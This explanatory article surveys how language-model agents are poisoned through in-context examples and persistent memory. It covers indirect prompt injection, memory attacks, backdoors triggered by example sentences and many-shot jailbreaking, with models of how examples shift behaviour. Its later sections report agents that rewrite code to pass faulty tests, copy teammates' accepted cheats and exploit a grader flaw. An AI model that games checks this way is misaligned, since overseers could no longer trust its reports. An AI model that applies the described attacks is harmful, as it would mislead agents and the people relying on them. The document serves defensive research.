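# Poisoned examples and poisoned memory in language-model agents

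## In-context learning, agent memory and what it means to poison them

Poisoned examples and poisoned memories are pieces of text that lead a language-model agent to act on a false rule. The examples are in the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers, while the memories are in a store that the agent consults in later tasks. Neither attack changes the model itself, unlike the older practice of corrupting the data a model trains on.

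### Learning from the prompt

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. The prediction depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text available to it at that moment, called the context window. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the window as a kind of working memory. It holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own replies. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's current leading models accept a million tokens, compared with 2,048 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

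*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed how much GPT-3 could learn from its prompt alone. The prompt contained worked examples, each an input with its desired output (an English sentence and its French translation, say), followed by a final input whose output the model had to supply. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from its prompt and its weights do not change. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, changed the weights and typically needed thousands of labelled examples or more.

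Each worked example is a "shot". Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, because no more would fit in the model's context window, and called the setting few-shot. Context windows have since grown enough for researchers to also study many-shot prompts, which *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) describes as holding up to hundreds or even thousands of examples. With more examples, a model can learn a rule more firmly, even if the rule is false.

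Bigger models also gained more from the examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, GPT-3's scores rose steadily with model size when the prompt had no examples, and faster when it did. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. The difference probably matters little to an attacker, since the examples determine which rule the model follows either way.

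Examples do not usually state the rule, though, so the agent has to infer it and may get it wrong. Suppose a company uses an agent to approve expense claims. The agent's prompt contains a dozen past cases, and every claim marked "field travel" was approved without a receipt. When a new field-travel claim arrives for a large hotel bill, again with no receipt, the agent approves it because it has inferred that such claims never need one.

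The dozen cases fit that rule, but they fit others equally well. Perhaps all the claims were small and small claims are exempt, or perhaps a manager had waived receipts for one trip to a place where nobody issues them. The agent can't tell from the cases which explanation is right. It got the scope wrong, meaning the range of situations in which a preference or procedure is warranted. The result is a false policy, a rule of action inferred from misleading examples or records and then applied where it should not be. If someone planted or altered the cases to cause this, it is few-shot poisoning (or many-shot, with enough cases), even if every case is true.

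### Agents and the memory cycle

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools are software functions that read email, query a database, run code or send a payment. The expense agent opens a claim, looks up the employee, checks the attachments and calls the payment system, using the result of each step to decide the next.

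All this happens within a session, which is one task or conversation with its own context window. The window is lost when the session ends, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, says that each session begins with a fresh one. Agent memory is whatever the system carries from one session to the next, such as notes, extracted facts, summaries or records of past cases. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger window helps a model recall more within a session, but its contents do not carry over to the next session by themselves.

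An agent with memory therefore runs the same cycle each time: retrieve, act, write. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for comparing how memory systems behave under poisoning, set the cycle out formally. Let Mₜ be the contents of memory after session t, let xₜ be the user's request, and let τₜ be the whole record of the session (the request, the agent's actions, what its tools returned, the final reply). Then

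cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The first line describes retrieval. Before the session starts, an operation ρ selects items from the existing memory that seem relevant to the request, often by searching for those closest to it in meaning. The system places the result cₜ in the context window with the request, and the agent then acts. The second line describes the write, in which an operation U uses the record of the session to update the memory.

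If a misleading document appears among the tool results of session 1, it becomes part of τ₁, and U may carry some version of it into M₁. In session 2, ρ may return that version as part of c₂, where it appears beside the user's own words. Neither equation has a term for who wrote what. To track this, a system has to keep a separate record of provenance, meaning where a memory came from and what it derives from. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) find no robust mechanism for this in current agents.

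*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides U into two operations. The first extracts candidate memories from what has just happened, and the second fits them into the existing store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding what looks useless. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar division into writing, managing and reading. Memory formation, the process by which experiences become stored memory, consists of selecting, summarising and merging. A memory can therefore change after the session that produced it, even if nobody deliberately edits it.

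### The main forms of memory

The simplest form of agent memory is a notes file that the agent loads every time. Claude Code has two kinds: instructions that the user writes, and notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes in every session. Both kinds are only text in the context window. According to the documentation, Claude treats them as context and nothing enforces them, so users need a separate mechanism to guarantee that an action is blocked.

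Other systems store more than fits in the model's context window and search it. Mem0 uses a model to extract short facts from each session and stores them for search. A-MEM keeps notes and links related ones, so a search that finds one note can also return those linked to it. Graphiti builds a knowledge graph of entities, such as people and companies, and the relations between them, and its searches return relations from the graph. These differences affect how much of a planted text is kept when the system writes to memory and how often that text later returns to the context window.

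An agent may also store whole past cases and use them as examples. EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital records by writing code, saves each question with the knowledge and solution it used. When a new question comes in, it retrieves similar records, so its memory supplies the examples for in-context learning. Hu and colleagues count few-shot prompting as a form of long-term memory, with past examples as the reusable knowledge. The expense company's agent could have collected its dozen cases over a quarter's work, without anyone typing them into a prompt, and would then retrieve them as records of its own past work.

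Some agents also turn a completed task into a "skill", a set of steps to load and follow whenever a similar task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider it more damaging to poison a skill than a stored fact, because a skill directly governs what the agent does, while a fact informs its reasoning.

Finally, an agent may replace a full context window with a summary in the middle of a long task, which developers call compaction. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, the model summarises the conversation so far, and the agent carries on with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. The summary need not outlast the task, but some agents also save it to their long-term store. Compaction could make a false policy more convincing. "Field travel: no receipts" is short and sounds useful, so a summariser could well keep it while dropping the twelve small amounts that might have made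 a careful reader doubt it.

Agent memory resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks things up in a library of documents before it answers. The usual difference is that people maintain the library, whereas the agent's own activity fills its memory. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction has become less clear, and research on poisoning covers both kinds of store. Early attacks planted text in document libraries, and later ones targeted agent memory.

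### What poisoning changes, and for how long

Someone who wants the expense agent to wave through field-travel claims has three places to work.

One place bad cases can enter is the training data. If enough of them do, they change the model's weights, and the model applies the false policy for every customer until somebody retrains or replaces it.

The prompt is another. Three invented cases slipped into today's window affect today's decisions, and tomorrow's session starts clean. (Unless the cases sit in a template that the developer reuses every morning, in which case they last as long as the template does.)

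Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store or form a memory that later makes it act as the attacker wishes. The model's weights don't change and the context window still empties at the end of each session, but the poisoned memory returns when the agent next retrieves it. The attack affects only agents that read the poisoned store. Deletion can in principle remove the memory, if someone notices it and also finds any summaries or later notes it has spread to. Until then, as Lin and colleagues put it, the entry can return in an indefinite number of sessions.

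This timing matters when testing an agent. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) separates attacks that take effect within a single request from those planted in one request and triggered by a later one, which may be entirely innocent. Agents that mostly resisted the single-request attacks remained vulnerable to the delayed ones, so a test that ended with the session would have missed the vulnerability.

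### Indirect prompt injection

The best-known way to get hostile text in front of an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. This works because a model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens. As Dash and colleagues explain, no structural boundary in that sequence separates instructions from data.

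Ordinary injection works only while the hostile text is in the agent's context window, but an injection that is written to memory once can also affect later tasks. In an example from *MemoryDojo*, by Yang and colleagues, an email contains a false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that believes the claim may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may store the false preference and apply it to every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its window.

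Poisoned examples don't need to contain instructions. A planted expense case is just a record of a claim, an amount and a decision, in the same format as the cases around it, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands has little to detect. Dash and colleagues call these attacks "weak-signal" because nothing in the raw text reveals them, and they include invented records of past successes in this category.

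### Who the attacker might be

*PerMIT* (2026) lists three ways to poison an agent's memory, each suggesting a different attacker: direct access to the memory store, ordinary queries, and content that the agent picks up as it works.

Someone with access to the store, such as an employee with database rights or a supplier of ready-made records, can write false records straight into it. Early work assumed this access, which is a strong assumption. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, required an attacker who could write to the store. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded in at least 80% of cases with fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned.

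Another user of a shared agent has less power, but it may be enough for an attack. In MINJA, a 2025 attack, the attacker only asks questions, and the agent writes the malicious record itself. At the expense company, the attacker would be a colleague who files claims like everyone else.

An attacker who can only write a web page or an email has the least access. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot read or edit the memory, alter the system prompt or pose as the user, and who does not know which model is running. In *MemoryDojo* the attacker can add text only once, to a single tool result. I would worry about this kind of attacker most, if only because anybody can send an email.

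 The routes by which such text gets into memory differ from one agent design to another.

Success rates for these attackers can't be compared directly, because papers count successes differently. An attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. Dash and colleagues, however, score a success once the planted instruction reaches the store. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues use the term for an attack that works in the session where the text arrives, and they count later sessions separately. Lin and colleagues report that InjecMEM, an attack that needs a single interaction, succeeded on one memory system in 76.6% of the cases where the agent retrieved the planted record, and in 35.6% when failed retrievals also counted as failed attacks.

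### False policies without an attacker

An agent's memory can be poisoned without anyone meaning harm. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several people from one shared memory. In its opening example, a user asks a hospital-records agent to count last year's patients and gets the right answer, zero. A second user asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets two. The agent stores this exchange. When a third user asks the original question without that explanation, the agent wrongly answers two and doesn't tell the user that it relied on someone else's definition.

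In tests with GPT-4o on two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace, harmless conventions of this kind changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers wrote the conventions by hand, paired each with later tasks on a related subject, and kept only tasks that the agent got right without the shared memory. The rates therefore show how readily a convention spreads when a related question follows it, but give little indication of how often that happens in an ordinary office.

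The expense agent could go wrong in this way. If a manager waives receipts for one team on one trip and the agent files the approvals under "field travel", it could later apply the waiver to someone on a different team who claims for a hotel in a city where every hotel prints receipts.

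## How a few poisoned examples teach a false rule

The expense agent went wrong because its past cases fitted more than one rule. How easily someone could steer it to the wrong rule depends on what a language model learns from worked examples. Early studies of this question seemed to produce opposite results.

### Format or rule

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 worked examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice ones. Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences, for instance, lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. These results suggested that models used the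 examples to learn what kind of text to expect and which answers they could choose from, but had learned the rule itself in training. If that were always true, poisoning a model's examples with false labels would have little effect.

A year later, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels instead of randomising them, labelling every positive review in the prompt "negative" and every negative review "positive". They marked the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped rule perfectly would score zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The flipped labels had little effect on small models, and accuracy in the GPT-3 family dropped to about the level of guessing but no lower.

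These findings conflict less than they seem to. On a task with two possible answers, random labels are right half the time, so they support the ordinary rule about as much as its reverse, while flipped labels all support the reverse. Min and colleagues saw some sign of this in their data, where one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two effects. In task recognition, the examples reveal which familiar task this is, and the model applies what it already knows. In task learning, the model picks up a new link between inputs and answers. With random labels, the model can rely only on recognition. With arbitrary symbols in place of the labels (a number for "positive", another for "negative"), it has to learn the link from the examples. Over 16 datasets,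 scores with symbols rose with model size and the number of examples, while scores with random labels stayed flat. Examples can therefore reveal a task's format or change its rule, and changing the rule matters more for a false policy.

How readily a model adopts flipped labels depends on more than its size. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made models less likely to adopt them. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored some of that ability by training models on arbitrary labels. Newer results for small models are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight flipped examples of movie-review sentiment, and its accuracy fell to 47.4%, against 90.4% with no examples. That is close to guessing, so the examples disrupted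 the old rule without fully teaching the new one. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) likewise reports that models struggle badly with flipped labels when they have only the prompt to learn from. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped answers on some tasks.

Flipped sentiment labels are probably among the harder false rules to teach, because they contradict what the words "positive" and "negative" mean. Models learn those meanings more firmly in training than any rule that field travel needs a receipt, so a false rule exempting field travel is probably easier to teach.

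### The odds of a false rule

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered a way to reason about such differences. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what sort of document it is reading, a short biography for example. They proposed that it treats a prompt in the same way, inferring the hidden "concept" behind the examples. Its prediction is then an average over the possible concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

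p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Every further example raises the weight of the concepts that predicted it well and lowers the weight of the others.

Suppose the expense agent has only two concepts to choose between, with invented figures for each. Under the true rule, managers approve a quarter of the field-travel claims that arrive without a receipt, because some are small enough to be exempt. Under the false rule, field travel never needs a receipt, and managers approve three quarters of these claims and refuse the rest for other reasons. An approval is three times as likely under the false rule (0.75 against 0.25), so each misleading case multiplies the odds of the false rule by 3. A refusal is three times as likely under the true rule, so each clean case divides those odds by 3. After m misleading cases and c clean ones,

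odds of the false rule = starting odds × 3ᵐ⁻ᶜ

and the probability of the false rule is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

| Starting odds | Misleading cases | Clean cases | Final odds | Probability of the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3 | 0 | 27 to 10 | 73% |
| 1 to 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 3 | 0 | 27 to 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 9 | 0 | 19,683 to 10,000 | 66% |
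| 1 to 10,000 | 9 | 6 | 27 to 10,000 | 0.3% |

The starting odds reflect everything the model brings to the prompt, including its training and whatever the system prompt says about receipts. They matter a great deal when there are three cases. But each case multiplies the odds, so a rule that starts out a thousand times less plausible needs only six more cases to become the more likely one. The starting odds alone are therefore weak protection against a determined attacker who has room for more examples.

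The chance of a wrong payment depends on both rules, not only on the 73% probability of the false one. Averaged over both, the agent's predicted chance of approval rises from 30% before the three cases to 61% after them. If the agent always takes the likelier action, it switches from refusing to approving.

### What the calculation leaves out

Real prompts differ from this calculation in several ways, most of which matter for poisoning. The calculation considers only two rules, while a model could infer dozens. It also treats the cases as independent, so three copies of one approval would count as three pieces of evidence. Its result doesn't depend on the order of the cases, but *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon et al., 2025) reports that models often change their predictions when the same examples are reordered. The paper also reports that averaging over orderings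 brings the predictions closer to the Bayesian answer, but an attacker needs only one ordering that works. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describe further departures from the Bayesian answer, including a tendency to weigh evidence by its position in the prompt.

The fixed factor of 3 is also a simplification. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits models' behaviour with a similar formula in which each additional example counts for less. This is consistent with the power laws that researchers have measured in longer prompts.

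Still, the Bayesian picture seems good enough to reason with. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of flips from a biased coin. The models' estimates broadly followed the Bayesian update, and the errors came mainly from poor starting odds. Flips in the prompt also affected the estimates more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. That is a little worrying for a company that writes its receipt policy in the system prompt and then fills the context window with past cases. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently. These models aren't necessarily safer, since they will also follow misleading evidence more faithfully.

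The most serious omission is the possibility of an attacker. The factor of 3 assumes that the approvals reached the prompt through ordinary business. If someone picked or invented them, they would have appeared whichever rule was true, so their factor should be close to 1. A model can make that correction only with information about where the cases came from, which a bare list of claims, amounts and decisions doesn't include.

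### What the attacker changes

The simplest method is to mislabel examples. On the Bayesian account, wrong labels that agree with one another should do more harm than scattered ones, and recent evidence on accidental errors supports this. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) studied commercial models that classify a text by estimating how likely each of several listed answers is to be right. For each new text, the test system retrieved similar labelled examples from a pool and added them to the prompt. When 30% of the examples in the pool had a plausible wrong label, one model, TypeSafe's Jev, lost 7.0 points of accuracy, and six others lost an average of 12.6. Four of those six did worse than they had with no examples.

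Bodner then compared wrong labels spread over several options with wrong labels that all named the same option. Using the same wrong option lowered Jev's score by over 13 points more than spreading the labels did, and lowered the scores of all six other models by 2.8 to 10.1 points more. Deleting the affected examples lowered Jev's score far less than relabelling them, so most of the harm came from the false labels rather than the loss of good examples. The experiment involved no attacker, but an attacker who can choose the labels will naturally make them all name the same wrong option.

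A careful reviewer can spot wrong labels. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called ICLAttack that avoids this problem by using only correct labels. It creates a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. The attacker adds an innocuous sentence to some examples that share one label, such as negative reviews. A model that reads these examples may link the sentence with the label and then label any review negative if it contains the sentence.

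True examples can teach a false rule if a particular sentence appears only in the negative ones. If the sentence had nothing to do with the label, and half the examples were negative, five independent appearances would all fall on negative examples only once in 32 times, so the pattern is evidence for a connection. The remaining examples don't contradict it, because the sentence isn't in them. Such an attack is hard to notice in ordinary use for the same reason: the trigger never comes up, so the model answers as before.

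Zhao and colleagues poisoned four to six of roughly 10 to 12 examples. On the OPT family of open models, the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time, averaged over three datasets covering sentiment, offensive language and news topics. This rate counts only test texts that did not already belong to the target label. With clean examples, the trigger sentence alone produced the target label in under 3% of cases on the three models they checked. Accuracy on texts without the trigger stayed about the same. A second version of the attack altered the phrase that introduces each answer, so the user's text needed no trigger, and it worked about as well.

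These rates apply to a setting where the attacker controls how the service builds its examples and users can only submit queries. Success also depended on the trigger's position. On one OPT model, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with the trigger in its usual place but only 36% or 20% of the time when the researchers put it elsewhere. Larger models were not clearly safer, as the attack still worked in 87% of cases on Falcon-180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also report a 92.7% success rate on GPT-4 for a summarising task, but there they changed the labels and used biased instructions, so the result is weak evidence about correctly labelled examples.

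For models that reason step by step, an attacker can poison the worked reasoning as well as the answer. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) traces this line of work back to BadChain, an attack that put triggers into few-shot examples to manipulate a model's reasoning. A later attack, SABER, did the same for writing code. According to *Thought-Transfer*, all of these attacks need someone to intervene while the model is in use, by intercepting the user's input, controlling the system prompt or inserting the examples. This is hard for an outsider when people assemble the prompt by hand, but easier when an agent retrieves its own stored cases as examples.

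An attacker can also leave the labels alone and change only the wording. ICLPoison, an attack described in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), makes up to five small edits per example by replacing words with synonyms, altering characters or adding a few tokens. The attacker chooses the edits for their effect on a model's hidden states, the internal numbers that represent the prompt as the model processes it. The paper assumes that the attacker can edit some or all of the pool from which a service draws its examples but doesn't know which model the service runs, and so tunes the edits on an open model.

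The tests covered eight models and five classification tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Llama2-7B's accuracy at judging movie reviews fell from 88.6% to 18.5% when the attack replaced words in the examples with synonyms. Giving the examples random labels lowered it only to 82.1%. An attack tuned on Llama2-7B also lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 10 points on average. In these tests, the whole pool of examples was poisoned. When only a tenth of the pool was poisoned, Llama2-7B still lost more than 7 points on the movie reviews.

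The very low scores are hard to interpret. Movie-review sentiment has two possible answers, so a model that was guessing at random should score about 50%. A score of 18.5% implies that the model either reversed its answers or often gave invalid labels, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. In either case, the attacker has not taught the model a rule of their choosing. ICLPoison makes a service unreliable, but ICLAttack lets an attacker control its answers, which is more dangerous for an agent that approves payments. ICLPoison could be harder to diagnose, though.

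### Copying an accepted cheat

Most of these attacks were tested on long-superseded models answering one-word classification questions. The closest evidence for current agents comes from a study of cheating, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models, mostly OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so an honest solution always failed that test. The instructions forbade any special handling of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

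When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. An automatic check marked a submission "accepted" if its code passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The cheats in these teams were not planted, so the gap could partly reflect problems that made cheating more likely. Later experiments therefore planted the same cheat in otherwise identical records, and in one of them 81 of 84 agents copied it.

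An accepted cheat is a poisoned example in the sense used here. It contains no instruction, and it leads agents to infer that special-casing the tests is fine in this project when their instructions say the opposite. One such example could be enough:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

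If we treat these shares as odds, the first example of cheating multiplied gpt-4.1's odds of cheating by about 60, and the next two together multiplied them by only about 2.5. The shares are proportions of agents, not measures of belief, but they fit poorly with a constant factor of 3 per case.

The 44% for gpt-5.6-luna with no cheat in view is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced this kind of difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be marked accepted. Given only that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents seem to have read an honest description of how the check worked as permission to cheat.

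Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be true. The "accepted" label acts as permission, and the code shows a method that works where every honest attempt has failed. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but later agents can still see the method.

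Honest cases did not cancel misleading ones either, contrary to the calculation. Six honest teammates who all failed the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%, presumably because their failures showed that honest work would not pass. Explicit warnings helped more. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in a chat message, cheating was 20% if the cheat had no label, but 82% if the record labelled it as accepted. Telling agents that the record was only for information barely helped, with gpt-4.1's cheating rate falling from 86% to 80%. Labelling stored cases as background may therefore not make them safe.

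Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission carried an "accepted" label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents copied the cheat, so copying evidently depends as much on the task as on what the neighbours do.

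Not every model behaved the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the developer's training in general may not explain the result. The experiments cover only one kind of task with one kind of flaw. They show that an example can override a written rule in current models, but not how often this would happen in an expense department.

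An accepted cheat seems to influence later work more when the agent can see the earlier conversation than when it has only notes. When a new problem with a blank record followed in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had encountered an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%, so these notes, at least, passed on little of the false policy.

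Poisoned examples can spread further through a shared library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of theorem-proving agents. One agent found a flaw in the grader and recorded it in its own memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a common library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

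## Why more examples teach a false rule more firmly

Vaid's agents often needed only one accepted cheat to learn a false rule. Other false rules take more examples to teach because developers have trained models to resist them more strongly. The best-studied case is the refusal of dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues built one entirely from examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*.

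### Hundreds of false examples

The attacker writes a fake conversation in which an assistant answers hundreds of requests that a real one would refuse, then adds the request they want answered at the end. The attacker sends the whole conversation to the model as one message. This requires developer access to the model, because products such as ChatGPT don't let users insert replies that the assistant never gave.

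The main target was Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anil and colleagues counted how often it helped with harmful requests, answered yes-or-no questions as a malevolent person would, and insulted people who had asked something harmless. The attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. For harmful requests, the success rate had not levelled off when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, give malevolent answers to the personality questions.

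Claude 2.0 seems to have learned a broader rule when the examples were more varied. Examples about discrimination alone did not get it to help with deception, but examples from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. In the same way, a hundred hotel claims approved without receipts might teach the expense agent only that hotel claims don't need them, while a hundred such approvals across hotels, meals and taxis might teach it that receipts aren't needed for any claim.

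### The power law

A success rate is a crude measure of such an attack, because it can stay at zero while the attack gets steadily closer to working. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-probability (NLL) of the unwanted answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. An NLL of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.005%, an NLL of 1 to 37%, and an NLL of 0 to certainty. With enough examples, the NLL fell along a power law:

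NLL(n) = C·n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples, C is the NLL after one example, and α sets how fast the NLL falls as examples accumulate. The full version adds a constant for cases where the NLL levels off above zero. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the law is a straight line; C sets its intercept and α sets its slope.

Suppose C is 10 and α is 0.5. The NLL is then 10 divided by the square root of n, and it falls to 1 at 100 examples. If safety training doubles C and leaves α unchanged, the model needs 400 examples to reach an NLL of 1.

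| Examples | NLL, C = 10 | Probability | NLL, C = 20 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 25 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |

These invented figures suit an agent that chooses between "approve" and "refuse" better than one that writes a long answer. Any exact wording of a long text is improbable, so its NLL can be in the hundreds even when the model is sure to comply. The law describes how quickly examples move a model towards an answer, but researchers still have to count successes separately.

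Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law on six harmless benchmarks, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense. This suggests that the attack relies on the ordinary in-context learning that makes examples useful. If so, a developer who weakened that ability would also weaken the product. They also showed that two simplified mechanisms, based on parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, would produce power laws, but they did not test whether real models work this way.

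Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. In the example above, with C at 20, a small increase in α from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the number of examples needed for an NLL of 1 from 400 to about 150, which undoes most of what the safety training achieved.

However, more examples help on some tasks more than others. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports steady gains on tasks that need no reasoning, but unstable results when the examples contain worked reasoning and the model was not built for reasoning. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew. An attacker who wants to teach a simple rule about receipts probably faces the easier case, a task that needs no reasoning.

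### Why safety training delayed the effect

Anil and colleagues tracked C and α during the two usual kinds of safety training, supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers). Both raised C without lowering α. After training, a model was less likely to misbehave when it saw few or no examples, but it learned from additional examples as fast as before.

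They then trained models specifically to resist the attack. They used supervised fine-tuning on good responses to attacks containing up to ten examples, then tested the models on attacks with up to 30. Again, C rose and α barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result.

This was disappointing because raising C increases the number of examples an attack needs but doesn't stop it from working. An NLL of 1 takes C^(1/α) examples. With α at 0.5, doubling C from 10 to 20 raises that number from 100 to 400. Keeping C at 10 and halving α to 0.25 would raise it to 10,000, and with α at zero the examples would have no effect. A developer who raises C may see an attack of the original length fail and wrongly conclude that the training has fixed the problem.

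Delaying an attack until it has four times as many examples does not stop it if the prompt has room for them. A million-token context window holds about 14 times as much text as the longest of these attacks, so the extra examples would fit. Combining the examples with another type of jailbreak also reduced the number needed, so an attacker may not have to add any.

### Explaining the curve

The Bayesian account from the previous section offers one reason why training might raise C and leave α unchanged. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve with separate terms for the prior (which corresponds to the starting odds used earlier), how probable the examples are under each behaviour, and how efficiently the model learns from them. Safety training could in principle change any of these.

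In the curve fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, the prior for unsafe behaviour was lower after instruction tuning than before, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. In small models trained on artificial data, modest fine-tuning likewise changed the priors far more than what the models knew about each task. On this view, the training teaches the model that bad behaviour is rarely wanted, and several hundred examples are enough evidence for it to infer that the behaviour is wanted this time.

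The Bayesian curve's fit does not prove that the models learn in a Bayesian way. Across seven Gemma and Llama models, its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve that does not assume Bayesian learning. The Bayesian curve was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but that test used only the small artificial models. Arora and colleagues conclude only that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning.

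*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* combines the Bayesian and power-law accounts. Its formula for the odds of a false rule after n examples is

log odds = b + γ·n^β

where b is the logarithm of the starting odds, γ is the strength of the first example, and β is less than 1, so later examples count for less. Take starting odds of 1 to 10,000, with γ at 1 and β at 0.5. After 25 examples the probability of the false rule is only 1.5%. It reaches 23% after 64 examples, 69% after 100 and 94% after 144. The tipping point, where the false rule becomes the likelier one, comes at about 85 examples. (With the constant factor of 3 used earlier, nine would have been enough.) If training squares the starting odds to 1 in 100 million, the tipping point moves to about 340, four times as far.

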